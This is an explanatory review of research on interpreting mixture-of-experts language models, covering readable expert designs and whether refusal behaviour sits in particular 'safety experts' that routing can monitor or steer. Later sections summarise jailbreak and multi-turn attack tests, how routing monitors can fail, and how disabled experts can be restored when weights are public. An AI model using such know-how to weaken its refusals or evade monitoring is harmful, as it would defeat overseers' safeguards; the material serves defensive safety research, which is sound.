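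A missing label is even weaker evidence. A model may contain a great deal of knowledge about pathogens even if none of its labels mention them. Labels come from each expert's 40 strongest passages in a sample of general text, and a rare subject may not appear among them. The knowledge may also be in attention or another part of the model that the labels don't cover.

Routing logs make poor alarms for similar reasons. Suppose an OLMoE expert runs on every token about a dangerous subject, and one token in 1,000 is about that subject. With even routing, the expert runs on 125 of the 1,000 tokens, so 124 of its 125 activations are false alarms. An alarm based on the size of the expert's contribution might do better, but the auditor would have to measure that alarm's error rate on ordinary text, where the expert's label has not been tested.

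Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and checking them by switching experts off and testing unusual inputs. For a safety decision, an auditor would also want to measure at least three things: how well the label fits a random sample of the tokens the expert receives, how much the ability named in the label declines when the expert is switched off, and how much unrelated abilities decline at the same time.

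## Can a model be built so that its experts are readable?

Developers trained the models described so far for accurate predictions and an even load across experts, and researchers looked for readable parts afterwards. Other designers build readability into the architecture or the training objective. Their goals range from letting a person read the entire formula behind a prediction to just knowing which subject a group of experts serves.

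### Experts that fit on a page

*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) sets the strictest standard. A person can read each expert in full, because it is either a linear regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) or a shallow decision tree. A gate picks one expert for each prediction. In the most transparent version the gate is linear too, so the whole model compares a few sums and then applies the formula of the expert it selects.

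For a dataset on electricity use, the researchers print a complete model with two experts. Call three past readings a, b and c, from newest to oldest, and the experts' recent errors e₁ and e₂. The gate computes

score 1 = −0.05a + 0.03b + 0.90c + 0.38e₁ − 0.06e₂

score 2 = −0.03a + 0.11b + 0.08c + 0.23e₁ + 0.05e₂

and the expert with the higher score makes the forecast:

expert 1: −0.049a − 0.29b + 1.17c

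expert 2: −0.081a − 0.23b + 1.13c

If all three readings are 1 and the errors are zero, the scores are 0.88 and 0.16, so expert 1 forecasts 0.831. Expert 2 would have forecast 0.819. The formulas make it clear that the two experts do almost the same job and that the choice between them depends mainly on the oldest reading. Oddly, a large recent error by either expert raises its own score more than the other's. If the errors are squared errors, as the paper defines them, the gate tends to favour whichever expert has just done badly. This would be harder to spot in a neural-network gate.

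The price of this transparency depends on the data. On electricity use, the readable model forecast as well as the best neural network (a squared error of 0.158 against 0.159 at the shortest horizon). On daily sales at a chain of stores, with 30 input features, it did much worse:

| Model for store sales | Gate | Experts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear regression | – | – | 1,499 |
| Mixture | linear | 20 linear | 1,299 |
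| Mixture | linear | 20 trees | 821 |
| Mixture | neural network | 20 trees | 548 |
| Ordinary neural network | – | – | 458 |

With 20 trees, most of the performance gap to the ordinary network comes from using a readable gate. Ismail and colleagues also built a hybrid that sends easy cases to trees and hard ones to a pre-trained neural network. Its error was 452 when trees made 43% of the predictions, but in that version a neural network also sorts the easy cases from the hard ones.

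In a test of readability, fifteen participants saw a prediction with an explanation and had to say whether a change in the input would raise, lower or not affect the output. They were right in 69% of cases with the mixture's formulas and in 42% with SHAP, a common method for explaining trained neural networks. Guessing would give 33%. The comparison is biased toward the mixture, because participants were predicting two different models and a linear formula is easier to predict than a network. The mixture in this study was also the version with 20 linear experts and a linear gate, and its error on store sales was almost three times the network's.

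Another test used artificial data in which the correct output was always one of three inputs. With the linear gate, each expert gave the most weight to the correct input. With a neural gate, one expert put weight on the wrong input, and the researchers could see the fault in its coefficients.

Ismail and colleagues leave text and images to future work, and their method would be hard to extend to language models. A reader can interpret a weight of 0.9 on "number of customers" because the input has a name. An expert in a language model takes as input a residual-stream vector whose coordinates have no names and often mix several features, so a linear formula over them would be short but meaningless. A language model also routes inputs to experts in every layer, and each layer's inputs depend on the earlier routing. Designers of readable language models therefore try to narrow what each expert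 does instead of writing it as a formula.

### Thousands of experts from shared parts

Using many more experts can make each one more specialized. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, Oldfield and colleagues (2024) found that one expert in a 32-expert image model handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256 experts, many handled a single class of image or a group of similar classes. But each ordinary expert needs its own weight matrix, so the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of experts.

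Their solution builds all the matrices from common ingredients. Let x be the input and g the list of gate values, one for each expert. The layer has R input directions bᵣ, R output directions cᵣ and, for each r, a list qᵣ with one number per expert. It computes

output = Σ (bᵣ · x)(qᵣ · g) cᵣ, summing over r from 1 to R

This gives exactly the same result as running every expert and adding up the outputs weighted by g, but the layer never writes out the experts' matrices. With 256 experts and vectors of 768 numbers, separate matrices would need 151 million parameters, while the shared version with R = 512 needs 512 × (256 + 768 + 768), or about 0.9 million. The gate uses a relative of the softmax that can output exact zeros, and because the layer makes no top-k choice, training needs no load balancing.

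An expert in this design is only a column of R numbers, which set how strongly it uses each shared direction. Deleting an expert therefore leaves the shared directions in the model.

The researchers tested the experts by switching them off. They fine-tuned an existing image model, CLIP, to sort pictures into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, set one expert's matrix to zero at a time, and recorded the share of its accuracy that each class lost. Write these losses as a list d. The ideal expert has a loss of 1 for a single class and 0 for all others, and the score is the distance from that ideal:

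p = ‖d − ideal‖

If removing an expert eliminates all accuracy on a single class, the expert has p = 0. If removing it halves accuracy on two classes, p = √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71, and if removing it reduces accuracy on a single class by only a tenth, p = 0.9. A high score can therefore mean that an expert is dispensable or that it affects several classes. The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024.

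This is a good test because people had labelled the images beforehand and the researchers measured the effect of removing experts instead of relying on resemblance. But the average leaves out experts whose removal changed nothing. The classes are also the labels the model had learned to predict, so narrow experts are easier to obtain for them than for concepts that weren't labelled in training.

Oldfield and colleagues also used the experts to correct a bias. A classifier of celebrity photographs recognised blond hair on only 41% of blond men. They averaged the gate values over training images of blond men, then raised the "blond" score of new images in proportion to how closely their gate values matched this average. Accuracy on blond men rose to 85%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. Changing the decision threshold without using the experts improved accuracy on blond men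 about as much but lowered overall accuracy to 92.4%.

The evidence for language is much thinner. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters and 256 experts per block. The loss was 2.893, against 2.876 for the original design with the same number of parameters, a difference of less than 2% in perplexity. They show four hand-picked experts, including one for compound adjectives and one for equality signs in code. They also show the first twelve experts in one layer, unfiltered, and some of these respond to more than one theme.

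To test steering, Oldfield and colleagues trained a larger GPT-2 with 2,048 experts per layer and added a chosen expert's typical input vector to every token's activation. Without the added vector, two of eight continuations of "The biggest issue of today's world is" mentioned the climate. With the vector from a "weather" expert, nearly all of them were about heat, rain or drought, though they often made little sense. The researchers admit that they picked these examples by hand and that many experts "do not steer the generations in such an interpretable high-level manner". They don't give a success rate, so the demonstration shows only that some experts can be used to steer the model's output.

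### A quarter of a million experts per layer

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, took the number of experts much further, to 262,144 in each layer. They build every expert from two halves. In one version, the first half is an input matrix Uᵢ and the second an output matrix Vⱼ, and leaving out constant terms, expert (i, j) computes

E(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x)

where σ is here a generic activation function. Three first halves and three second halves give nine experts, and 512 of each give 512 × 512 = 262,144. The number of parameters thus grows only with the square root of the number of experts. An earlier design, PEER, stored each expert separately, and a million single-neuron experts would have needed 4.3 billion parameters per layer.

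Two routers choose the halves independently, and an expert's weight is the product of the two choices. Suppose one router gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to first halves 1 and 2, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.3 to second halves 1 and 2. Four experts then run, with weights of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. The routers cannot choose experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) without also running the two cross-combinations. (Monet has several such pairs of routers per layer, which loosens the restriction.)

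The number of experts is thus a count of combinations of halves, and each half belongs to 512 experts. An operator can disable a single expert by setting its product to zero at run time, but if the model's weights are public, anyone could undo this. Deleting the expert's parameters would also damage the 1,022 other experts that share one of its halves.

Monet's training objective rewards confident routing as well as even use of the experts. The researchers trained models of up to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the better version of the largest model scored 51.1%, against 52.0% for a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters. For comparison, they took Google's Gemma 2 2B and replaced activations with sparse autoencoders' reconstructions. The average fell from 57.1% to 47.3% when they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward layers, and to 33.7%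 when they replaced the residual stream. Building the sparse parts in from the start reduced scores much less than inserting them later, at least with those autoencoders.

The evidence that individual experts are monosemantic consists of chosen examples. Park and colleagues label expert 147,040 in one model "Chemical Compounds", and the tokens that activate it most strongly include the O in HClO and parts of SO₂ and CCl₄. But the top few also include the F in "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which look like the names of two preparations being compared. The expert may respond to short codes of letters and digits, whether or not they stand for a compound. Having someone who has seen only the label classify new passages would distinguish the two readings.

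Interpreting how the model processes a single token also requires reading many expert labels. In sample output that Park and colleagues published with their code, the token "of" in "City and County of San Francisco" activates 11 experts and "County" activates 102.

Park and colleagues also removed knowledge from their models. They report that different groups of experts hold mutually exclusive knowledge, and that they could manipulate subject domains, programming languages and toxic output through these groups without degrading general performance. Removal is more informative than a list of top tokens, because removing the wrong experts would not produce the predicted loss. But models of this size have little subject knowledge to remove. On MMLU, a four-choice exam in 57 subjects, the 4.1-billion-parameter model scored 38.0% and the 1.4-billion version 35.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Even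 a perfect removal could lower these scores by only 10 to 13 points on average, so it would be hard to distinguish from a partial one.

Steering towards a chosen expert is more awkward, because an operator has to decide what to do with the other active experts. A post explaining *Monet* on the forum LessWrong suggests, as an idea for someone to try, training a version in which each router picks only one expert, so that the operator could swap it for another.

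### Sparse neurons inside the experts

Monet and the multilinear mixture are designed to make each expert readable. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, which applies the same goal to the neurons inside each expert. MoE-X builds on the observation that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most neurons are off. In the paper's chess models, each MoE layer has eight experts of 2,048 neurons, and two experts run for each token. The layer therefore has 16,384 neurons but uses at most 4,096 at a time, which is the width of the dense model used for comparison.

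MoE-X makes the activations sparser still. Its experts use ReLU, which can switch neurons off completely, and its router, unlike an ordinary one, favours the experts whose neurons would be most sparsely active on the token.

The researchers trained models on a database of 16 million online chess games and plotted the neurons' input vectors with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane. In MoE-X, the vectors of experts 0, 4, 6 and 7 formed clusters, which the researchers associate with interpretable factors. A Switch Transformer's vectors formed no meaningful clusters. On text, they report that MoE-X has lower perplexity than GPT-2 and is more interpretable than sparse autoencoders.

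The plot is the weaker part of this evidence. Its clusters indicate that an expert's neurons respond to similar inputs, but not that each neuron represents one concept, and only four of the eight experts are named. Chess allows a much stricter test because the moves determine the position of every piece. Researchers can therefore check whether a neuron fires exactly when, for example, a knight is under attack, without relying on anyone's interpretation of the neuron.

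### One pool of experts per document

*EMO*, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Allen Institute for AI, changes which experts a token may use during training, but not the experts themselves or their number. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so *EMO* makes them all choose from one pool of experts, without anyone having to label the subjects. Different documents can have different pools.

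For each document, the model averages every expert's routing probability pᵢ over all tokens and puts the d experts with the highest averages in the pool. It sets the probabilities of the other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

p̂ᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ for i in the pool, summing over the j in the pool

Each token then uses the k experts with the highest p̂ᵢ, as in ordinary top-k routing. Take a layer with four experts, a pool of two, one active expert per token and a document of three tokens:

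| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Standard choice | Choice within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | expert 1 | expert 1, weight 0.88 |
| Token 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | expert 3 | expert 1, weight 0.75 |
| Token 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | expert 2 | expert 2, weight 0.75 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.08 | | pool: experts 1 and 2 |

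Token 2 would have gone to expert 3, but expert 3 narrowly misses the pool. Expert 1 processes the token instead, with a weight of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, and training makes expert 1 better at processing it.

The rule makes it hard for an expert to specialise in, for example, prepositions. Every document contains prepositions, so such an expert would have to be in every pool, which load balancing discourages. An expert in medical vocabulary is useful in few documents, but it can process many tokens in each of them.

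Load balancing can also interfere with the rule. When the researchers computed the balancing penalty over only a few documents at a time, it conflicted with the pools and training became unstable. Computing it over a much larger and more varied set of documents largely removed the conflict. The researchers also had to vary the pool size. A model trained with pools of exactly 32 experts worked well with 32. With all 128 experts, it scored 33.6% on MMLU, against 38.1% for a model whose pool size changed at random from document to document.

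The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which it uses one billion per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and runs eight for each token. The researchers trained it on a trillion tokens and trained a standard mixture with the same architecture on the same data, so only the objective differs. They describe the full models as equally good, though EMO scored slightly higher on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of benchmarks. The pools thus seem to reduce performance slightly.

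The researchers then tested the model with only some of its experts. They grouped MMLU's subjects into 17 broader ones. For each, they ran 40% of the questions through the model, ranked the experts in every layer by average routing probability, kept only the top ones and tested the reduced model on the other 60%. They selected experts separately for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column shows results for a standard mixture trained with the pool rule only in a final 50 billion tokens.

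| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, GSM8K | Pool rule added late, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 12.0% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 11.0% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 11.7% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 12.2% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 6.9% | 32.1% |

EMO lost about one point when it kept a quarter of its experts, and about three when it kept an eighth. The standard mixture lost about 10 and 15 points, and the larger loss took it from 42.4% to barely above chance. A more elaborate method of choosing experts did not fix this, and choosing them at random quickly brought scores down to chance. With eight experts left, the standard mixture answered an arithmetic question with an endless string of "2005", while EMO solved it.

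In a separate test, the researchers chose the experts using a single prompt with a few worked examples, and the resulting subset did almost as well. The late conversion is also encouraging because it suggests that developers could make an existing model partly modular without retraining it from scratch. The subsets did poorly on MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of general questions, where smaller models trained from scratch beat them. The researchers left this category out of their averages because, they said, it is not a specific domain.

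These tests show that a small group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but a developer who wants to remove a capability needs the group to be necessary for it. Without the biology experts, the remaining 112 might still answer many biology questions, with help from attention and the shared expert. *EMO* suggests that operators could withhold biomedical experts in risky settings, but lists this as a future direction. Designs that assign dangerous knowledge to a particular module during training address the problem of removing a capability more directly.

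EMO's experts are also easier to describe as groups. The researchers took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. A language model then labelled the clusters. Labels for the standard mixture included prepositions, definite articles and forms of "to be", while those for EMO included health, US politics, and reviews of films and music.

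The training rule accounts for part of this result, since it made tokens from one document share experts. A second measurement avoids this problem by averaging the routing for each of 24 subjects, over 20 million labeled web documents, and comparing the averages. If each document's pool of experts were arbitrary, the differences would cancel out and all subjects would look alike. They did look alike in the standard mixture, where most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.6. In EMO most pairs were below 0.4, and related subjects were closer to each other than unrelated ones. The separation was clear only in the later layers.

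Someone monitoring EMO could therefore infer a document's subject from its routing with some confidence. The researchers propose watching for mismatches, such as a mathematics question that activates the creative-writing experts. But the subject is often clear from the text itself, and none of these measurements cover what a single expert contributes.

### Independent tests and chosen examples

| Design | What a person reads | Evidence that it is readable | Largest scale |
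|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues | the whole formula | people predicted the model's response; artificial data with known answers | a few dozen experts |
| Oldfield and colleagues | one expert | images: switching off experts, with labelled classes; text: chosen examples | GPT-2 with 2,048 experts per layer |
| Park and colleagues | one expert, or a group | single experts: chosen examples; groups: removal of domains | 4.1 billion parameters |
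| Yang and colleagues | neurons in an expert | plotted clusters; comparison with sparse autoencoders | eight experts per layer in the chess models |
| *EMO* | a group of experts | subject labels from outside the model; scores with few experts kept | 14 billion parameters |

The independent tests are strongest where correct labels already existed, as with image classes or the subjects of web pages. No such labels exist for the fine-grained jobs that a single expert might do in a language model. For those jobs, Oldfield's and Park's groups rely on examples instead, although their claims about single experts are the most ambitious ones for language.

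Experts can be tested fairly even when their correct descriptions aren't known. The *RouterInterp* test, which checks an expert's description against unseen passages, would also work for Monet's experts or EMO's groups. It would need only a random sample of experts, rather than those that look most readable, and a standard mixture trained on the same data for comparison. *EMO* released both its own model and a standard mixture trained on the same data.

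## Does refusal sit in particular experts, and can routing steer it?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as helping to frame someone for a crime. Several research groups have reported that a few "safety experts" are closely involved in these refusals. If they are right, an operator could monitor those experts or make the router use them more. However, the usual measurement can identify experts that have nothing to do with refusal.

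### Counting selections on harmful and harmless prompts

Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and log the router's choices. For each expert i they compute

Δᵢ = pᵢ(harmful) − pᵢ(harmless)

where pᵢ is the share of tokens for which the router selects expert i. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, prefer this difference to a ratio because ratios are unreliable for rarely used experts. An expert with 50 selections in one set and one in the other has a ratio of 50, but both counts may be noise.

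The main weakness of the measurement is that harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and wording. Suppose each set has 1,000 tokens, and half of the harmful set is about chemistry but only a tenth of the harmless set. One expert runs on half of all chemistry tokens and on 5% of all others, whatever the user intends:

| | Chemistry tokens | Expert runs on | Other tokens | Expert runs on | Total rate |
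|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 500 | 250 | 500 | 25 | 27.5% |
| Harmless prompts | 100 | 50 | 900 | 45 | 9.5% |

The expert has a Δ of 18 percentage points, so it would look like a safety expert even though the difference within each topic is zero. Differences in length, tone and phrasing can have the same effect. Researchers can reduce the problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, or by using the same prompt twice with different answers.

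### Evidence for safety experts

Fayyaz and colleagues used the second approach. They paired each harmful request from a public dataset with two answers, a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" and the harmful reply in the dataset. They counted the router's expert selections on the answer tokens only. Both versions contain the same request, so its topic cannot explain a difference in the selections.

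In all six models tested, some experts ran much more often on one kind of answer than on another. The experts with the largest differences were mostly in the middle layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the word "Sorry" alone activated 45 of the 50 experts most strongly associated with safe answers.

The wording of the refusals could also explain that last result. They came from a list of only 12 sentences, most of them apologies or flat statements of inability, while the harmful replies were varied. An expert that handles apologies would get a high score even if it played no part in the decision to refuse. Comparing refusals with apologies in harmless conversations, such as a reply to a customer about a late parcel, would help distinguish experts that handle apologies from those involved in the decision to refuse.

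### Evidence against a small, fixed set

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, ran ten harmful and ten benign prompts through Mixtral-8x7B, which has 256 experts (eight in each of 32 layers), and computed each expert's share of the selections in its layer. That share would be 0.125 if the router used all eight equally. An expert counted as leaning towards one group of prompts if its average share was at least 0.05 higher for that group than for the other.

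He also used a second measure, based on gradients, which estimates how strongly the router's weights for an expert affect the model's prediction error.

| Measure | Lean towards harmful | Lean towards benign | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of selections | 18 | 22 | 216 |
| Gradient | 5 | 6 | 245 |

Measuring by selections places the experts most strongly associated with harmful prompts in layers 3 to 16, while measuring by gradients places all five in layers 18 to 26. The router's selections are most uneven around layers 8 to 15, while the gradients are largest in the final layers. Eight of the ten experts with the largest gradients are the same for harmful and benign prompts. Siddiky concludes that safety-related routing in Mixtral is subtle, depends on depth, and is spread over many experts.

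The study is a small course project, and its counts are imprecise. Siddiky looked at the scores and then picked thresholds that isolated a small group of experts, so the counts of 18 and 22 partly reflect that choice. He does not say whether he matched the two groups of prompts by topic or length. With only ten prompts in each group, some experts would probably pass the threshold by chance. To estimate how many, one could draw two random groups of ten from a larger set of benign prompts and count the experts that "lean" towards either group.

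In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) counted only the router's first choice of expert for each token in gpt-oss-20b. Most experts had a difference near zero and a few had a large one. This pattern is weak evidence for safety experts because the model runs four experts per token, and the first choice has on average just 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. The order among the four therefore hardly matters to the layer's output.

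Counting only first choices can show a large difference between harmful and harmless tokens even when an expert is selected about equally often on both. Suppose an expert is among the top four on 70% of tokens in both sets, but ranks first on 40% of harmful tokens and 10% of harmless ones. The difference is 30 points when counting first choices and zero when counting all selections. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four experts, the entropy of the selection frequencies, which is higher when selections are more evenly spread, rose by 38%. They conclude that the apparent concentration largely disappears. Part of the rise comes from the counting method itself, because counting four different experts per token always spreads the selections over at least four experts. Recomputing Δ for each expert with all selections would be a more direct test.

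In gpt-oss-20b, the outputs of experts with large differences carried more of the refusal signal than those of randomly chosen experts, but this was not the case in Mixtral or OLMoE. A routing log was therefore useful for locating refusal in only one of the three models.

Marbut and colleagues found that the refusal signal was spread unevenly over several layers and experts. A single expert could carry much of it, but some of it bypassed a layer's experts and reached the residual stream through attention or from earlier layers. The share that bypassed the experts seemed to grow when the system prompt (operator instructions placed before the user's message) included safety rules. They suggest that attention picks up rules stated in the text, while the feed-forward part holds refusal behaviour learned in training, but they have not tested attention separately. If they are right, monitoring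 experts would miss much of the refusal behaviour that comes from an operator's instructions.

### Topic changes the route more than refusal does

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, measured the confounder directly. They compared routes by Jensen-Shannon divergence, where zero means no difference. In one test, they began coding and translation requests with a fixed phrase that makes a model refuse. The phrase hardly changed routing, with a divergence of 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation. Switching between coding and translation changed routing far more, with or without the phrase.

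This comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because each altered request still contains the original word for word, while Python tasks and Cherokee sentences have almost nothing in common. In a fairer second test, they matched harmful requests with benign ones that had the same topic and structure, and found a divergence of 0.10, compared with about 0.23 for randomly paired requests. Matching therefore removed more than half of the divergence, and the remaining 0.10 may include small differences in wording as well as in intent.

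In a third test, they paired the same harmful request with a refusal and with a compliant answer, much as Fayyaz and colleagues had done. In three models, the routes for these two answers were more alike than the routes for refusals of two different requests. They infer that the router mainly responds to what a text is about, and that a model can refuse or comply along nearly the same route.

A few safety experts could still exist. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 384 expert selections for each token, eight in each of 48 layers. If refusing changed 15 of them, 96% of the route would stay the same and the average divergence would be small. Zhang and colleagues show that large routing differences between unmatched prompts come mostly from topic, but Fayyaz and colleagues show that the selection of some experts differs even when the request is held constant.

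The studies may also be measuring different things. Marbut and colleagues suggest that some experts may help detect a harmful request and others may help write the refusal. Counting how often each expert is selected on the prompt would tend to find the first group, while counting on the answer would tend to find the second.

### Favouring chosen experts

It is easier to judge whether an expert matters for refusal by changing the routing and observing what the model does. SteerMoE, a method from Fayyaz and colleagues, ranks experts by how much their selection differs between two contrasting behaviours, then promotes some experts or suppresses others while the model runs.

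For each token, SteerMoE first converts the router's logits to log-probabilities, because the range of logits varies between models and layers. It then raises a favoured expert's score to just above the highest score in the layer:

new score = highest score + ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The rest of the layer works as usual. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, the log-probabilities are −0.45, −1.45, −2.35 and −3.45. If expert 3 is the favoured one, its score rises from −2.35 to −0.44. The layer now runs experts 3 and 1, with weights of about 0.50 each. Expert 2, which had a weight of 0.27, no longer runs, and expert 1's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.50.

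Fayyaz and colleagues describe this as a minimal change because the favoured expert never gets all the weight. But it always gets at least an equal share among the active experts, which is half of the layer's routed output in a model that runs two experts and an eighth in one that runs eight. This happens on every token, including commas and others on which the expert would normally be inactive.

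Holding an expert back instead moves its score to just below the lowest in the layer. The researchers found this gentler than favouring one, because the router can still choose among all the others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, as more experts were steered, favouring them damaged fluency much sooner than holding them back.

To make models safer, however, they only favoured experts, and just 15 of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 20 of 256 in Mixtral, and five in each of the other four models. They then used a separate classifier, Llama Guard, to measure the share of responses to harmful prompts that were safe. One of the tests used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

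| Test | Prompts | Qwen3-30B-A3B, before and after | Mixtral-8x7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests inside a jailbreak | 60 | 7%, 27% | 12%, 17% |
| TDC 2023 | 100 | 98%, 100% | 74%, 77% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 100%, 100% | 66%, 80% |
| AdvBench | 500 | 100%, 100% | 82%, 86% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of "up to" 20 points. This is the first result for Qwen3, where safe responses rose from about four to 16 out of 60 and nearly three quarters were still unsafe. The other Qwen3 scores were already close to 100%, so the method had little room to improve them. Mixtral refused less reliably to begin with and improved on all four tests, by 3 to 14 points.

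Side effects were small in the researchers' tests. All models still answered 100 harmless questions containing alarming verbs, such as how to "capture" precious moments, and their text remained fluent. But the paper reports no comparison with favouring the same number of randomly chosen experts, so it does not show that the improvement depends on these particular ones.

### Making a model follow its source text

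Fayyaz and colleagues used the same method to make models rely more on a supplied document than on what they had learned in training. They showed each model questions with and without a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, and counted how often each expert was selected on the words of the question. Then they favoured experts that ran more often with the passage and held back those that ran more often without it. Given a document stating that Google had developed the iPod, Qwen3 answered "Apple" before steering and "Google" after.

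They tested this on documents with altered facts, documents that contradicted each other, and documents with the answer removed. When the answer is missing, the model should reply that the question is unanswerable. Ordinary reading questions served as a control.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered facts (MQuAKE) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 47 → 74 |
| Altered facts (CF-TriviaQA) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 71 → 79 |
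| Altered facts (FaithEval) | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 64 → 68 |
| Contradictory documents | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 52 → 55 |
| Answer removed | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 49 → 28 |
| Ordinary reading questions | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 95 → 88 |

Mixtral made the largest gain, 27 points, in repeating altered facts, but it became worse at detecting that an answer was missing and lost seven points on the control. The steering may have pushed it to take an answer from the document whether or not the document contained one. The researchers had to intervene heavily in Mixtral, favouring ten experts and holding back 100 of its 256. Qwen3 improved on all five tests of faithfulness with a much smaller share held back, 500 of its 6,144 experts.

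Steering a model to follow its source more closely can raise its scores on altered facts without making it safer, because the model will also repeat the source's errors more often. This kind of steering therefore suits an operator who has reason to trust the documents.

### A fitted shift for every expert

SteerMoE counts selections and ignores the order in which they happen. It also ignores experts that narrowly miss being selected. te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, try to use this missing information. They train a small LSTM, the type of gated network described earlier, to read the router's logits for all experts, token by token, and predict whether the model will respond safely. They then search for a set of shifts, called a mask, that would turn the LSTM's prediction to "safe":

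new logit = old logit + α · σ · s

Here s is the shift for one expert, σ is the typical spread of logits in its layer, and α sets the overall strength. The search penalises the sum of the absolute shifts, and the researchers set the smallest shifts to zero, so the mask acts mainly on the experts that influence the prediction most. The mask is the same for every prompt and applies only while the model reads the conversation, not while it writes.

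A shift of this kind changes the selection only when the logits are close. Suppose σ is 1.1, α is 1 and expert 3 has s = 0.5, so its logit rises by 0.55. In the example with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, expert 3's logit rises to 0.65, which is still below expert 2's, so the selection stays the same. On a token where expert 3's logit starts at 0.6, it rises to 1.15 and expert 3 displaces expert 2. SteerMoE would have forced expert 3 into the selection in both cases.

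The researchers tested the mask on conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several turns. A model withstood an attack if none of its responses was harmful or incoherent. Across seven models, the mask raised the average share of attacks withstood from 52.5% to 83.9%. The researchers also tested three models against an AI attacker that knew a mask was in use and adapted its messages to the models' responses. The models withstood the attacker on 30.7% of its harmful objectives without the mask and 74.3% with it.

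The protection also made the models refuse 3.3 percentage points more of the harmless questions and lowered their average accuracy on three general benchmarks by 3.8 points. The loss was largest in Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE, where each layer runs only two experts, so a single swap replaces half of them. The strength, α, also needs careful tuning, because raising it to 1.5 on Phi-3.5-MoE cut the success rate to 20%, far below the rate without a mask.

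On the same test, SteerMoE raised the average only from 52.5% to 58.4%. Te Lintelo and colleagues, who developed MASCing, ran this comparison, and Fayyaz and colleagues had developed SteerMoE on single requests, not long conversations. When te Lintelo and colleagues forced the experts selected by MASCing to run, as SteerMoE does with its own, the average was 69.0%. MASCing's choice of experts and its gentler shift therefore both seem to contribute to its result.

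### Does it matter which experts the mask shifts?

The LSTM could have learned something other than safety. Its safe examples were single harmful instructions that the model refused, while its unsafe examples were whole conversations that led to a harmful response. Both involve harmful requests, but they come from different datasets and differ in length and format. The training data also doesn't include the language model's responses to altered routing. The researchers add random shifts to the data but keep the original labels. The mask is therefore a hypothesis that needs to be tested on the language model itself.

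Te Lintelo and colleagues ran the control that the SteerMoE study lacks. They kept the size and number of the shifts but moved them to other experts. They also replaced the LSTM with simpler predictors.

| Version | Phi-3.5-MoE: prediction accuracy | Phi-3.5-MoE: attacks withstood | Qwen3-30B-A3B: prediction accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: attacks withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 57.6% | – | 47.2% |
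| Full method | 91.5% | 80.8% | 94.5% | 89.2% |
| Shifts moved to other experts in the same layer | – | 56.3% | – | 45.7% |
| Shifts moved to experts in any layer | – | 51.6% | – | 41.1% |
| LSTM that reads tokens in random order | 88.4% | 64.1% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Linear classifier on averaged logits | 80.6% | 57.9% | 84.7% | 48.5% |

Applying the same shifts to other experts gave no protection, so the benefit depends on which experts the mask shifts. This is the best evidence so far that particular experts matter for safe behaviour, at least in these two models. The loss of general accuracy suggests that some of those experts also contribute to general tasks.

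The linear classifier predicted with more than 80% accuracy, from the routing logits, whether a response would be safe, but masking experts based on its results had almost no effect. The routing contained information about the outcome, but the classifier had not identified the experts that caused it. A monitor that accurately predicts harmful responses from routing logs may therefore be useless for preventing them.

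The researchers also built a mask that makes models decline to give personal opinions on political questions. In four models, the share of these questions on which the model took no side rose from 31.8% to 75.4%. The choice of experts mattered less here in Phi-3.5-MoE, where moving the shifts to other experts in the same layers kept 56% of the gain, compared with only 12% in Qwen3. Some of the effect seems to come from disturbing the right layers, whichever experts are involved.

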